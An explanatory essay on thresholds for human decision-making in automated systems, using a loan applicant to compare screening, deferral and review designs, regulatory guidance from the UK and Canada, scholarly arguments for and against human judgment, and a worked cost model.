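# When must a consequential decision be made by a person? Thresholds for human decision-making in automated systems

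## What counts as a decision made by a person?

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people, such as whether a bank lends to them, an employer interviews them or a state pays them a benefit. Organisations use it for speed and for consistency across large numbers of cases. Legislators and regulators have responded by reserving some of these decisions for a person, or by giving the people affected a right to human review. Any such rule needs a threshold, based on stakes, effects or type of decision, beyond which a person must decide or review. Decisions that matter enough to someone's life to cross that threshold are often called consequential, though each law defines them differently.

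Even an ordinary bank loan is enough to raise doubt about what it means for a person to decide. People who argue about where the threshold belongs tend to assume that everyone already knows.

### One loan application, five ways

Amira, a self-employed plumber, asks her bank for £6,000 to replace a van. The bank's software gives her application a score between 0 and 100. Amira is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses an automated system to make or support decisions. The bank could handle her application in at least five ways.

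- The machine decides alone. The software refuses every application that scores below 60 and pays out on the rest, and nobody at the bank reads Amira's file. This is an automated decision: a computer system fixes the outcome without a person judging the case.
- The machine decides, and a person reviews on request. The refusal still arrives within seconds, but the letter tells Amira that she can ask a loan officer to take a second look. This is human review: a person reconsiders an automated outcome afterwards, usually because the decision subject asked.
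- The machine screens, and a person judges those who pass. The software refuses everyone below 40. An officer reads the remaining files and chooses among them.
- The machine recommends, and a person decides. The officer sees the score, a suggested answer and Amira's file, and then settles the matter. This is decision support.
- A person decides unaided, from the file and perhaps a conversation.

When the software only recommends, or plays no part, an officer judges Amira's case before any outcome takes effect. That is a prior human decision, even if the software influences the officer. *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025) describes nearly the same case, in which a bank employee grants or refuses credit based on an AI system's assessment, and classes the decision as partly automated. It finds the risks of discrimination much the same as under full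 automation, because people may follow a recommendation blindly (automation bias).

Many real systems add deferral, in which the software settles some cases and passes the others to a person. Amira's bank might pay out automatically above 75, refuse automatically below 45, and send everything in between to an officer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's work in 1970 on the trade-off between the errors a system makes and the cases it declines to decide. Later researchers trained systems to learn when to defer together with the predictions themselves, an approach that *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) dates from Madras and colleagues in 2018. The same paper adds that officers have limited time, so the burden of passing on one more file depends on how many are already waiting. A high deferral rate therefore does not prove that cases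 are treated carefully, and *READY or Not* (2026) points out that the rate does not measure what happens to the deferred cases.

It also matters which outcomes are automated. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes two public systems that automate only favourable decisions. Under the EU regulation on ETIAS, a travel authorisation scheme for visitors who do not need a visa, the system issues the authorisation if its database checks find nothing, and national officials handle every application that produces a hit. Norway's immigration directorate uses software that can approve family immigration and citizenship applications, and a caseworker assesses any that it does not approve. Screening at Amira's bank does the opposite, with software making the refusals and people making the approvals.

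Engineers have often tried to put such arrangements on a single scale. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, and slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, list its ten levels. At level 1 the human performs the whole task, at level 3 the computer offers options and suggests one, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human. Three of the loan designs fit well enough. The unaided officer is at level 1, the recommendation at level 3, and the machine alone at level 7 or above. Screening does not fit because it treats different applicants at different levels, with those it refuses near the top of the scale and those who pass near the bottom. Review on request does not fit either. At level 6 a human can stop the computer within a set time, but that human is the operator, and the scale has no place for an applicant like Amira.

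Baum and Laux, in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), propose classifying a person's involvement by its causal role instead of its level. Involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce an outcome without it, as when a loan requires an officer's signature. It is corrective if the process runs by itself but the person can stop, change or override the result, as an officer reviewing automated loan decisions can. On their account, oversight proper is corrective. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes that routine approval therefore provides no oversight. For example, an officer who signs every application is necessary for each loan but has no effect on which loans are made.

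### The applicants nobody sees

Of the five designs, screening is the easiest to mistake for a process in which a person makes every decision. If Amira scores 38, the software refuses her and no officer opens the file, but the bank can still truthfully say that a loan officer personally approved every loan it made.

*Key findings*, from an inquiry into automated recruitment by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate posts. The company will have to reject at least 9,900 people. If a recruiter spent five minutes on each application, reading them all would take about 830 hours, or some 21 working weeks, so the company has a strong reason to let software reject applicants. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that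 a score below a set mark may end their application before a recruiter can look at it.

Most of the employers who spoke to the ICO believed that they used their tools for decision support, but its *Meaningful human involvement* concluded that many of the decisions were automated in practice. In one of the case studies, a manager can see every candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green rating. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but reads the green candidates' answers and some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button. The same manager therefore makes human decisions about some candidates and passes on automated decisions about others.

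This evidence is limited because it comes from the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which drew on conversations with just over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. They volunteered, so they are not a representative sample. The ICO also cites a survey in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment staff said they automated rejections entirely, but the survey was run by a company that sells background checks. The pattern is still plausible, because recruiters with many applications have the least time for those that look least promising.

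Mistakes made at this stage also tend to stay hidden. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) notes that the two kinds of screening error have unequal consequences. A weak candidate who gets through takes up some interview time, but the interviewer can correct the error, whereas a good candidate whom the screen removes is permanently lost. Similarly, Amira's bank learns which of its borrowers default but never learns whether Amira would have repaid.

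*Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), by Binns and Veale, is the standard legal treatment of this problem. It argues that a process can appear to have adequate human input overall while some of the people it affects receive none. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, draws out the related difficulty of identifying which step in a chain is "the decision". That question has no clear answer at Barcelona's employment agency. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of the agency, follows a vacancy through seven stages. An employer writes the requirements, an analyst turns them into keywords, a platform searches and filters the profiles, and the same analyst picks a shortlist from the results, without formal criteria or a record of reasons. Someone whose profile lacks the right word never reaches that shortlist because of the combined effect of the employer's wording,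 the analyst's keywords and the platform's filter.

Sorting cases can affect their outcomes even when a person examines every one. Between 2015 and 2020 the British Home Office used a tool that put visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials scrutinised those in the higher levels more closely. When the tool was challenged in court, the department replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Officials did make the decisions, but Palmiotto reports that applicants of certain nationalities were more likely to be refused and waited longer. The department dropped the tool in August 2020, before a hearing. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Canada's federal rules cover any system that makes or supports a decision at any point in the process, even if an officer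 makes the final decision, so they apply without anyone having to identify a single step as the decision.

### Which decisions, what work, and when

Suppose Amira applies for a £6,000 loan from a bank that promises human involvement in every loan above £5,000. The bank would keep its promise if an officer studied her accounts for an hour, used one click to approve a batch of 300 refusals including hers, or answered her complaint six weeks later. The promise specifies which decisions involve a person, but not what the person must do or whether they must do it before the outcome takes effect. People who call for "a human in the loop" often don't separate these three questions, and a strict answer to one can hide a very weak answer to another.

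The usual standard for a decision made by a person is meaningful human involvement, which means that someone with the authority, information and time to change the outcome takes part. The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) adds that this person should be able to alter the decision, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data behind the result. Its example is an HR manager who reviews the records of an automatic clocking-in system before deciding whether to issue a warning for lateness. The ICO expects this involvement in each decision about each person. Spot checks do not qualify, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system does not qualify either, because the designers finish their work long before the individual case arises.

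Human review is worth more to an applicant if it happens before a refusal is sent, because the officer can stop the refusal from reaching her. If review comes afterwards, the refusal stands in the meantime, and she has to know that she can object and make the effort to do so. If 20 out of 1,000 refused applicants object, a person will have considered only 20 of the refusals. The ICO therefore treats a credit limit as an automated decision if a bank's algorithm sets it and staff examine it only when the customer challenges it.

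Some arrangements involve a person even later. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* describes tutors who read logs of students' conversations with an AI system and comment on its answers. Their comments may improve later answers but come too late to affect the conversation under review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes people "over the loop", who set a system's objectives and check its overall performance. This approach can handle any number of cases, but the people overseeing the system notice harm to an individual late.

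### What pushes a decision over the threshold

The ICO's draft guidance and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* show which features people use to decide whether a person made a decision. The Canadian tool is a compulsory questionnaire that sorts federal systems into four levels, from little impact to very high impact. Requirements, including those for human involvement, can increase with the level.

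A decision's significance depends most obviously on the size of its effect. The ICO considers how much a decision affects someone's finances, work, health, education, housing, access to essential services, reputation, behaviour and choices. An automatic refusal of online credit counts as significant, while a film recommendation ordinarily does not.

Under the British rules, a decision that changes someone's legal status is significant however small the sum. Fines, permits and tax bills all qualify because they alter what someone owes or may do. A £40 penalty is therefore significant, while Amira's £6,000 refusal can qualify only through its effect on her life.

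Reversibility also matters. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tool described decisions with little impact as reversible and brief, and those with very high impact as irreversible and perpetual. A decision that the deployer can reverse on paper may still do permanent damage. The bank can reverse its decision about Amira in a month, but the contract she lost because she had no van will have gone to someone else. Reversibility therefore affects when review should happen, since later review protects people only to the extent that somebody can still undo the outcome.

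A faulty rule that overcharges a million customers by £5 each does a great deal of harm in total, even though no single customer would think it worth a complaint. Considering only the effect on each person would miss that harm. But the more people a system affects, the harder it is to find staff to judge each case. Scale may therefore be a better reason to have people test and monitor the system than to have them decide every case.

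The case for having a person decide is stronger when the decision needs discretion. The ICO does not regard a system as making a decision when it only applies a rule that a human has fixed in advance, such as rejecting applicants who answer that they have no right to work in Britain, because a person has already decided what follows from that answer. Nobody had decided in advance what should follow from Amira's particular mix of income, debts and repayments. The distinction is fair, but an applicant who ticks the wrong box is still rejected without anyone looking at the application. The need for discretion is also a matter of degree. Palmiotto notes that when Britain processed millions of residence applications from Europeans after Brexit, software sent the more complex cases to more senior caseworkers.

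Finally, the ICO's guidance says that a decision with little impact on most people could be significant for a vulnerable person, such as a child. A week's delay in a payment is a nuisance to a household with savings but may cause one without savings to miss rent.

There is no generally accepted formula for combining these features. The Canadian tool adds up points, to a maximum of 169, but only 52 of them come from questions about impact on people and the environment, while 55 come from questions about the data the system uses. A system's level therefore only partly measures what is at stake for the person affected, because it also measures how risky the project is.

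### Whole categories or single cases

A threshold can apply to a category of decisions or to individual cases. Amira's bank might require an officer to decide every business loan, or only those above £25,000, those from applicants in financial difficulty, and those where the score is close to the cut-off. Canada's questionnaire works by category, since it sets one level for a whole system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a mixture, in which people monitor most decisions and individually approve those that exceed a certain value or concern vulnerable groups.

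Category thresholds are easy to state and check, but they take up officers' time with thousands of applications that any competent person would settle in the same way as the software. Tired officers handling obvious files are likely to start signing without reading. Case thresholds direct officers' effort to applications where their review might change the outcome. They also suit the features above, because vulnerability and reversibility vary from one applicant to the next. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, surveyed European case law and found that judging whether a decision has significant effects takes a case-by-case analysis along several dimensions (FPF, 2022).

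The difficulty with case thresholds is that software usually picks out the cases when there are thousands of applications a day, so an automated step determines who gets a human decision. If the system wrongly rates Amira as a clear refusal, or has no record that she is three weeks from losing her business, her file does not reach an officer. The ICO advises deployers to treat every decision of a given type as significant unless they are confident they can accurately separate the people who will be seriously affected from those who will not. A bank that prefers case thresholds can have officers read a random sample of the files its software rated as clear. That would show how often those ratings are wrong, but applicants outside the sample would still get no human decision.

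## Why might a person be needed when a machine errs less?

Suppose Amira's bank lends to every applicant for one month, waits to see who repays, and compares the results with what its software and its officers would each have decided. The software would have made fewer mistakes of both kinds, refusing fewer people who repaid and accepting fewer who defaulted. If the bank still has an officer decide, it will turn away more good borrowers and lose more money. Anyone who wants the officer to keep deciding must either dispute what the bank counted as a mistake or give a reason unrelated to mistakes.

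### The case against human judges

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, has explained in several papers why algorithms often outperform people. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) list human failings that algorithms can reduce or remove. People give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind, so a loan officer who dealt with a default yesterday may be harsher today. They also forget, miscalculate and mistype. Their judgments contain noise, which is variation that nothing in the cases explains, as when two officers decide the same file differently or one officer decides it differently on Monday and Friday.

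Noise is unfair as well as inaccurate. Even if the bank's officers are right on average, Amira's loan may depend on which officer reviews her file, and nobody could defend that to her. Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *In Praise of Computation*, point out that algorithms do not show this inconsistency and are often free of cognitive biases too. However, software trained on officers' past refusals may copy their prejudices. A fixed formula also returns the same score for the same file every time, but a language model may not, and Sunstein's paper with Gaffe acknowledges that the considerations for such models may differ.

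Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites American sentencing as a cautionary example. Federal judges once had to follow sentencing guidelines, which worked like a very simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court freed judges to depart from them, and differences between judges then grew, almost doubling in some places. Some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Huq accepts that unequal sentences alone do not prove injustice, since judges might have been responding to real differences between offenders, but he doubts they were. He also cites studies in which probation officers made predictions worse by overriding a risk score. Another study, of domestic violence cases, found that moving release decisions from judges to a machine could cut repeat offending from 20% to 10%.

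Sunstein and Gaffe think that preferring a person to a more accurate algorithm looks like a serious mistake. But they allow that someone might have a good reason to prefer the person in a particular case, and that accuracy may not be the only thing that matters.

It is also hard to say which of two deciders errs less. Amira's bank can define a mistake, but it still has to choose how many defaults it would accept to avoid refusing one good borrower. In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) examine the view that only outcomes matter, which would have the bank choose between officer and software by comparing their results. They conclude that there is no universally acceptable way to value those results. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely on quantifiable data and exclude the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. This objection is weak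 against a forecast of whether Amira will repay, because later events will show whether the forecast was right. It is much stronger against a system that ranks families by how much they deserve a council flat. No later event shows who deserved it, so a low error rate may only mean that the system agrees with what officials previously recorded.

### The case no rule foresaw

Amira's income halved last year because she broke her wrist. The wrist has healed and her customers have come back, but the software has no field for the injury. In the thousands of earlier loans it was trained on, people whose income halved tended to default, so it gives her a lower score.

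Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, uses cases like this to argue that only human judgment can meaningfully serve what he calls individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) describes the same ideal as the case-by-case assessment of unique individuals. A system that learns from past cases cannot meet this standard, because it can only generalise from them. More data would give the bank finer categories, but it would still treat Amira as a member of one. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, makes a similar point about courts. A prediction's authority comes from data about a population, whereas the law's credibility has traditionally come from examining the individual closely.

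The resulting threshold depends on how unusual a case is and hardly at all on the stakes. It would require a person to decide an unusual parking ticket case but not a typical mortgage application.

Huq replies that people generalise too. An officer who relaxes on hearing about the wrist relies on a belief about how plumbers recover from broken wrists. The bank could also give its software the same individual evidence it gives its officers. If injuries matter, the bank should add a field for them, which would help every injured applicant, not just the one who complained.

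That answers much of the argument, but the new field comes too late to help Amira, and next year's applicant will have a different story that nobody thought to list. A person can recognise that a fact matters without having met it before. This advantage has narrowed since Huq wrote, because a language model can now read Amira's letter about her wrist and take it into account. Binns's claim that only people can do individual justice therefore needs more support than the fact that scoring systems have a fixed set of inputs. The argument still works against the many systems that do have a fixed set, including the one at Amira's bank.

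In many public decisions, an unusual fact should not change the outcome, because the law has already settled which facts count. Huq contrasts a 50-mile-an-hour speed limit with an instruction to drive reasonably. A driver can raise new considerations when the question is whether the driving was reasonable, but has little room to do so when the question is how fast the car was going.

Huq's other objection concerns who would use a right to appeal to a person. He discusses data scientist Cathy O'Neil's account of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost her chance of federal housing assistance when an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came out only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Most people who hear the story want someone like Taylor to be able to reach a person, but Huq asks them to consider everyone else who would appeal, including applicants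 the system had rightly refused, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors. Whether people appeal probably depends more on their money, education and confidence than on whether they are in the right, and a reviewer cannot easily tell which applicants were wrongly refused. When an Elizabeth wins, she may take a benefit that would have gone to someone needier. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents who appeal against low grades that their children deserved, and win often enough to make the grades less accurate overall.

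Huq is right that one moving story cannot justify a procedure. But his evidence that reviewers add errors comes largely from sentencing and predicting reoffending, and a reviewer who learns that the system has confused two people has an easier job than a judge guessing who will commit a crime. Taylor's case is also a poor example of individual justice, because nothing about her situation was new. The record was wrong, and an accurate one would have been enough.

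Binns himself identifies two difficulties with individual justice. It has to coexist with consistency, and an officer who responds to the particulars of each file will sometimes treat similar people differently. It may also reach people unequally if only some applicants get human judgment. The second difficulty is serious for any bank that sends officers only the files with scores near the cut-off, because an unusual case need not have a borderline score, and Amira's wrist could just as easily leave her with a 20.

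Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith about a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes that the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both are right, but only the friend would have noticed if it had been another colour. Huq thinks the owner's kind of evidence is good enough for a forecast, but concedes that it works less well for holding people responsible for something they have done. If a benefits office stops payments to claimants because people like them often cheat, an honest claimant gains nothing by being honest, and the penalty deters nobody. Huq does not think this supports a general right to a human decision, since software can use individual evidence too, but it is a reason to set a stricter threshold for an accusation of fraud than for a credit score.

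### Judges who could stand in the dock

Some defenders of human judgment expect machines to get better at unusual cases and want an argument that will still hold when they do. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, say that the appeal to errors only people can catch will become less convincing, and they propose role-reversibility instead. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should themselves be exposed to decisions of that kind, so that the judge and the judged could in principle change places. Someone who knows this will judge with the thought "there but for the grace of God go I", and the judgment becomes part of democratic self-government.

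Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft today could be a defendant next year, in front of a jury that might include the neighbour. They consider this possible reversal of roles one of the best reasons to keep juries, though they don't claim it is why juries began. A machine judge runs no such risk, and they say the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when robots are defendants too.

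Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, describe this as a reason of duty that would hold even if machines became better in every respect a utilitarian could measure. Card and Smith picture such reasons as limits on the options available before anyone compares results. If conviction by machine is not an option, the machine's error rate is irrelevant. A routine shoplifting case then needs people as much as a murder trial does, because both end in citizens punishing a citizen.

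Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of what it achieves, and that a system with AI judges might achieve the same things by other means. For example, role-reversibility could encourage restraint, since a juror who might one day face the same sentence has a reason not to make it brutal. But a legislature could also restrain an AI judge by capping the sentences it may give. On this account, human judges need to be subject to judgment themselves because they are human, which does not imply that all judges need to be.

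The argument also depends on how real the exchange of places has to be. A salaried judge could in theory face eviction for unpaid rent, but this is unlikely, and the judge may find it hard to imagine. If the legal possibility is enough, the principle is easy to satisfy and may do little to change how anyone judges. If the prospect must be realistic, many human judges don't satisfy the principle either. The argument best fits juries drawn from the general public. It fits Amira's bank poorly because a loan officer may well need a loan one day, but Amira will never decide whether the officer gets it.

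### Being understood

A loan officer who reads that Amira will lose her business without a van knows roughly what that would be like. The software can score her application without that understanding. Solove and Matsumi argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not yet ready to handle and perhaps never will be. Many people see this as a matter of respect and think Amira is owed a decision by someone who can understand what it will do to her, even if the answer is the same.

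Huq distrusts the word "dignity", which often appears in such arguments, and cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using it in five different senses. He also questions whether people show more respect than machines do. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, an official may decide a case in minutes. The applicant has to reveal embarrassing facts to a powerful stranger who, unlike a machine, may take a dislike to her. Huq notes that users found the therapy chatbot Woebot easier to talk to because they did not feel judged, and he suggests that welfare claimants, who face a great deal of stigma, might welcome something similar. The comparison is weak because people choose to talk to a therapy chatbot, and it has no power to cut off their income.

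A defender of the respect argument can accept all of this about busy offices, because the argument is about what the decider is able to do, not how the meeting feels. An official who ignores an applicant has failed her, and she can say so, whereas it makes little sense to complain that a scoring formula should have listened. By this reasoning the hurried official is also at fault, so an organisation cannot satisfy the argument by giving a person two minutes per file. In practice, the argument supports a human decision, with time for a conversation, before someone can lose a home, a child or a livelihood. Few institutions could do that for every decision they make.

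Huq goes further and separates explanation from human contact. If Amira wants to know why the bank refused her, another program may explain a complex model better than an officer can. Once she has that explanation, her wish to talk to a person might be "little more than an aesthetic preference", and her children might not share it. Huq admits in a footnote that he lacks a complete answer to the legal philosopher T. R. S. Allan, who holds that the law's claim to people's allegiance depends on their taking part in it as responsible equals. Surveys of how much people value being heard cannot show whether Allan is right. Allan's argument concerns what a state owes its citizens, so it applies more easily to courts and benefit offices than to banks.

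### Someone to answer for it

If the software wrongly rejects Amira's loan application, she may struggle to find anyone to blame. No officer saw her file. The engineers did not write the rule it applied to her, because the software derived that rule from past loans, and they could not have predicted how it would treat her application. The manager who bought the system had seen good test results. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions for blame, roughly control over what happened and some ability to foresee it. Having an officer decide each application seems to fill the gap, because someone would always have made the decision.

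The gap may be smaller than it looks. Nobody at the bank foresaw that the scoring system would refuse Amira, but the bank knew it would refuse some good borrowers and chose to use it anyway. People also had control over the system, though they exercised it months before Amira applied. Huq emphasises how many choices people make in building such a tool, from selecting the training data and features to repeatedly adjusting the tool afterwards.

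Adding an officer can even make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight let agencies and their software vendors shirk accountability. When something goes wrong, they can blame the official who was supposed to catch it, even if that official had no real chance to do so. Green would make institutions responsible for oversight instead of relying on individual officials.

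The need for someone answerable therefore applies to every consequential decision, but it requires much less than the other arguments do. The bank could name a head of lending who approves the system, sees its error rates, can switch it off, and loses her job if she ignores a problem. She would never have to open Amira's file, but she would need real power over the system and something to lose.

### Mercy

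Sometimes everyone agrees on what the rules require and a person asks for leniency anyway. For example, a tenant might admit that she owes three months' rent and ask the landlord to wait until her new job starts. In the law, mercy means that an official uses discretion to soften a consequence that a person lawfully faces. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez trace the idea through Anaximander, Aristotle and Seneca, and argue that a humane legal system depends on mercy and that nobody can automate it, even in principle. They connect mercy to role-reversibility, because a judge who could be in the defendant's position is more willing to be merciful.

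Mercy may require that someone who could have insisted on a penalty chose to let it go. If so, software doesn't show mercy just by waiving penalties. A programmer could easily write a program that waives one penalty in twenty, or every penalty for people with young children, but the first would be a lottery and the second would be another rule. Whether a more capable machine could choose to let a penalty go depends on what choosing involves, which people disagree about.

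Huq's simpler objection is that mercy is discretionary, so nobody is entitled to it, and the hope of receiving it is a poor foundation for a right. He adds that mercy has become scarce even in criminal justice and sees no reason for its revival to begin with algorithms. But scarcity does not show that the remaining opportunities for mercy are worthless. And although a prisoner has no right to a pardon, a government that abolished pardons would still take away every prisoner's chance to ask for one. People can have a right to put their case to someone with the power to relent without having a right to succeed.

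The sentencing figures are a harder problem for defenders of mercy, because officials who are free to be lenient can favour some people over others. The racial disparities that some researchers found after 2005 suggest who may be disadvantaged. Allowing officials to reduce a penalty but never increase it would be a partial remedy, though they could still favour people who resemble themselves. Huq also sees a use for discretion apart from leniency, since legislators cannot anticipate everything and officials who depart from a rule can show where it needs to change. He regards this as a reason to keep people in some parts of a system, but not as grounds for giving each applicant a right to a human decision.

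The argument from mercy differs from the argument from respect because a person can grant mercy after the automated decision, as long as they do so before the penalty does its damage. Human review would therefore often be enough. For example, an authority could issue fines automatically if someone with the power to cancel them read the pleas.

### A right to a better machine

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". Someone who suspects a system has treated her badly would ask whether the system is sound, and a court could make the deployer fix it. At a minimum, the system should not rely on flawed training data and should meet common industry performance standards. Huq also wants it to respect due process, privacy and equality, but he leaves the details for later work. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* restates his position as a right to better decisions,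 whether from humans or machines.

The proposal has an advantage over individual review. If Amira persuades an officer to overlook her wrist, she gets her loan, but the software still marks down the next injured applicant. Forcing the bank to correct the software would help everyone in her position. Huq worries that reviewing cases one at a time takes effort that would do more good in testing the whole system, and may even delay fixing it.

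Huq's right offers much less to someone whom a sound system gets wrong. In the statistical sense, a score is well calibrated if the share of people at each level who repay matches the prediction. Suppose 70% of applicants with Amira's score would repay, just as the bank predicts, and the bank refuses them all because it wants 80%. Amira would have repaid, but the system is working as intended, so she has no complaint under Huq's right. He accepts this and compares it to criminal trials, where the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt allows some wrongful convictions. But a convicted person can usually appeal on the facts of her own case, without having to show that the court system as a whole is defective.

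Huq's doubts about individual rights also count against the right he proposes. He thinks scattered individuals provide an erratic check on powerful organisations, yet his right depends on someone suing over a badly calibrated system, and one refused applicant cannot see its error rates. The right would need to be backed by regular audits. With audits, it might help most applicants more than a conversation with an officer would, because it would reach people who never thought of complaining.

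The disagreement is narrower than the title of Huq's article suggests. He argues against a general right to a human decision covering the high-volume predictions that machines do well. He rules machines out where there is too little historical data or nothing well defined to predict, and he considers them unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, which in his view include many that courts now make. He also accepts that keeping a person involved could usefully slow the spread of lethal drones.

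### Four decisions

A driver gets a £40 ticket for stopping on a red line to help a man who had collapsed. The fine is small and the offence is clear, but no set of past tickets would have prepared a system for the driver's reason, so individual justice is a reason to have a person decide, as is mercy. Neither would be much of a reason if the driver had stopped to buy a coffee.

In a routine shoplifting case, a camera recorded the defendant taking a coat, and the court has dealt with a thousand others like it. Individual justice gives little reason for a person to decide such a case. Role-reversibility still requires people to decide the verdict, however predictable it is, because citizens are punishing one of their own.

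Even if a council has an accurate system and a strong case for removing a family from its home, respect would still require a person to hear the family before the decision takes effect, and a review six weeks later would not be enough.

A credit-card company might adjust the limits on a million accounts every night. Most of the changes are small, ordinary and easy to reverse, and nobody could review them all. The company still needs an executive who must explain the overall pattern of changes and can stop them, even though she will never judge an individual customer's limit.

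## Can the threshold be calculated?

An organisation can estimate how often its software and its staff make mistakes, how much harm a mistake does, and what it costs to have a person decide. From those estimates it can calculate when a person's decision is worth paying for. Engineers made such calculations long before anyone applied them to loans. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed a criterion for choosing between a person and an automatic system to watch for faults, based on how often each would miss a fault or raise a false alarm and the losses those errors would cause.

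### The basic rule

Let p be the share of cases the software gets wrong and q the share a person gets wrong. Let L be the loss from a wrong decision and c the extra cost of having a person decide. Leaving a case to the software costs pL on average. Giving it to a person costs qL + c, because people make mistakes too and need paying. The person is the better choice when pL is greater than qL + c, or in other words when

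(p − q)L > c

The left side is the average harm a person prevents per case, and the right side is the cost of preventing it. The threshold is therefore a loss of c/(p − q).

Suppose a state agency resets disability payments every year. Its software sets 6% of them too low, its caseworkers would set 4% too low, and having a caseworker decide costs $30 per case. For every hundred cases, using caseworkers would prevent two mistakes and cost $3,000, or $1,500 per mistake prevented. If a mistake does less than $1,500 of harm, the agency should leave the decisions to the software.

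Suppose each mistake does $1,000 of harm. The software makes 600 mistakes, which cost $600,000. The caseworkers make 400, which cost $400,000, but their pay adds $300,000, for a total of $700,000. If each mistake does $5,000 of harm, the software's mistakes cost $3 million, while the caseworkers' mistakes and pay together cost $2.3 million.

The threshold is very sensitive to the gap between the two error rates. If the caseworkers' true rate were 5%, the threshold would double to $3,000, and at 5.5% it would be $6,000. Few agencies know their error rates that precisely, and very low rates are especially hard to establish. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, calculates that a company would need to check about 2,995 independent items and find no errors to be 95% confident that the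 error rate is below one in a thousand.

A single figure for L also ignores differences in how much mistakes cost. Suppose 1% of the software's decisions are ruinous mistakes costing $10,000 each and 5% are minor ones costing $500 each, while caseworkers make each kind of mistake in 2% of their decisions. The caseworkers make fewer mistakes overall, but their mistakes cost an average of $210 per case, compared with $125 for the software's.

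### When people make more mistakes

If people err more often than the machine, p − q is negative and no stakes are high enough to justify having a person decide. Raising the stakes strengthens the case for the machine, since each additional human mistake does more damage.

Anyone who still wants a person to decide must add something to the left side. Call it v, the value of being judged by a person regardless of accuracy, whether for the sake of respect, mercy or democratic self-government. The rule becomes

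(p − q)L + v > c

If the agency's error rates were reversed, with the software wrong in 4% of cases and the caseworkers in 6%, a human decision would be worth having only if v exceeded $50 when a mistake costs $1,000, and $130 when it costs $5,000. If v were a flat $100, caseworkers should handle cases where a mistake costs less than $3,500 and leave the more serious ones to the software, which hardly anyone who defends human judgment wants.

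To avoid it, they have to hold that v rises faster with the stakes than the harm from the additional mistakes does. That is reasonable, since a hearing matters more to someone who may lose a home than to someone disputing a parking ticket. If v were 5% of the loss, caseworkers should decide whenever a mistake costs more than $1,000. If it were 1%, they should never decide. Two people can therefore agree on every error rate and that human judgment has value in itself, yet disagree about whether the most serious decisions need it.

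### When people can appeal

The agency could instead let the software decide and have a caseworker review any payment that someone appeals. Suppose the error rates are the original ones, 1,000 of the 10,000 people appeal, and each review costs $30. Suppose too that the caseworker corrects every wrong decision that people appeal, but a fifth of the harm from those decisions remains because the money arrives late.

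The software wrongs 600 people, and how well this works depends on how many of them appeal. If half appeal, the 300 who don't appeal bear the full loss and the 300 who do bear a fifth of it, for a total of 360 full losses. If only a tenth appeal, the total is 552.

| Arrangement | Total cost if a mistake does $1,000 of harm | Total cost if a mistake does $5,000 of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | $600,000 | $3,000,000 |
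| A caseworker decides every case | $700,000 | $2,300,000 |
| Software, and half of those wronged appeal | $390,000 | $1,830,000 |
| Software, and a tenth of those wronged appeal | $582,000 | $2,790,000 |

If half of the people wronged by automated decisions appeal, human review on request is better than having caseworkers decide every case, however much a mistake costs. If a tenth appeal, caseworkers should decide every case once a mistake costs more than about $1,780. At $5,000 a mistake, review on request is better only if at least about 30% of the people wronged ask for it.

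The agency receives 1,000 appeals either way, so it cannot tell from that number how well review is working. The success rate is 30% when half of those wronged appeal and 6% when a tenth do. In this example, the 6% rate means that people the software wronged are no more likely to appeal than anyone else, which is close to what Huq feared. An official could easily mistake it for evidence that the software is reliable.

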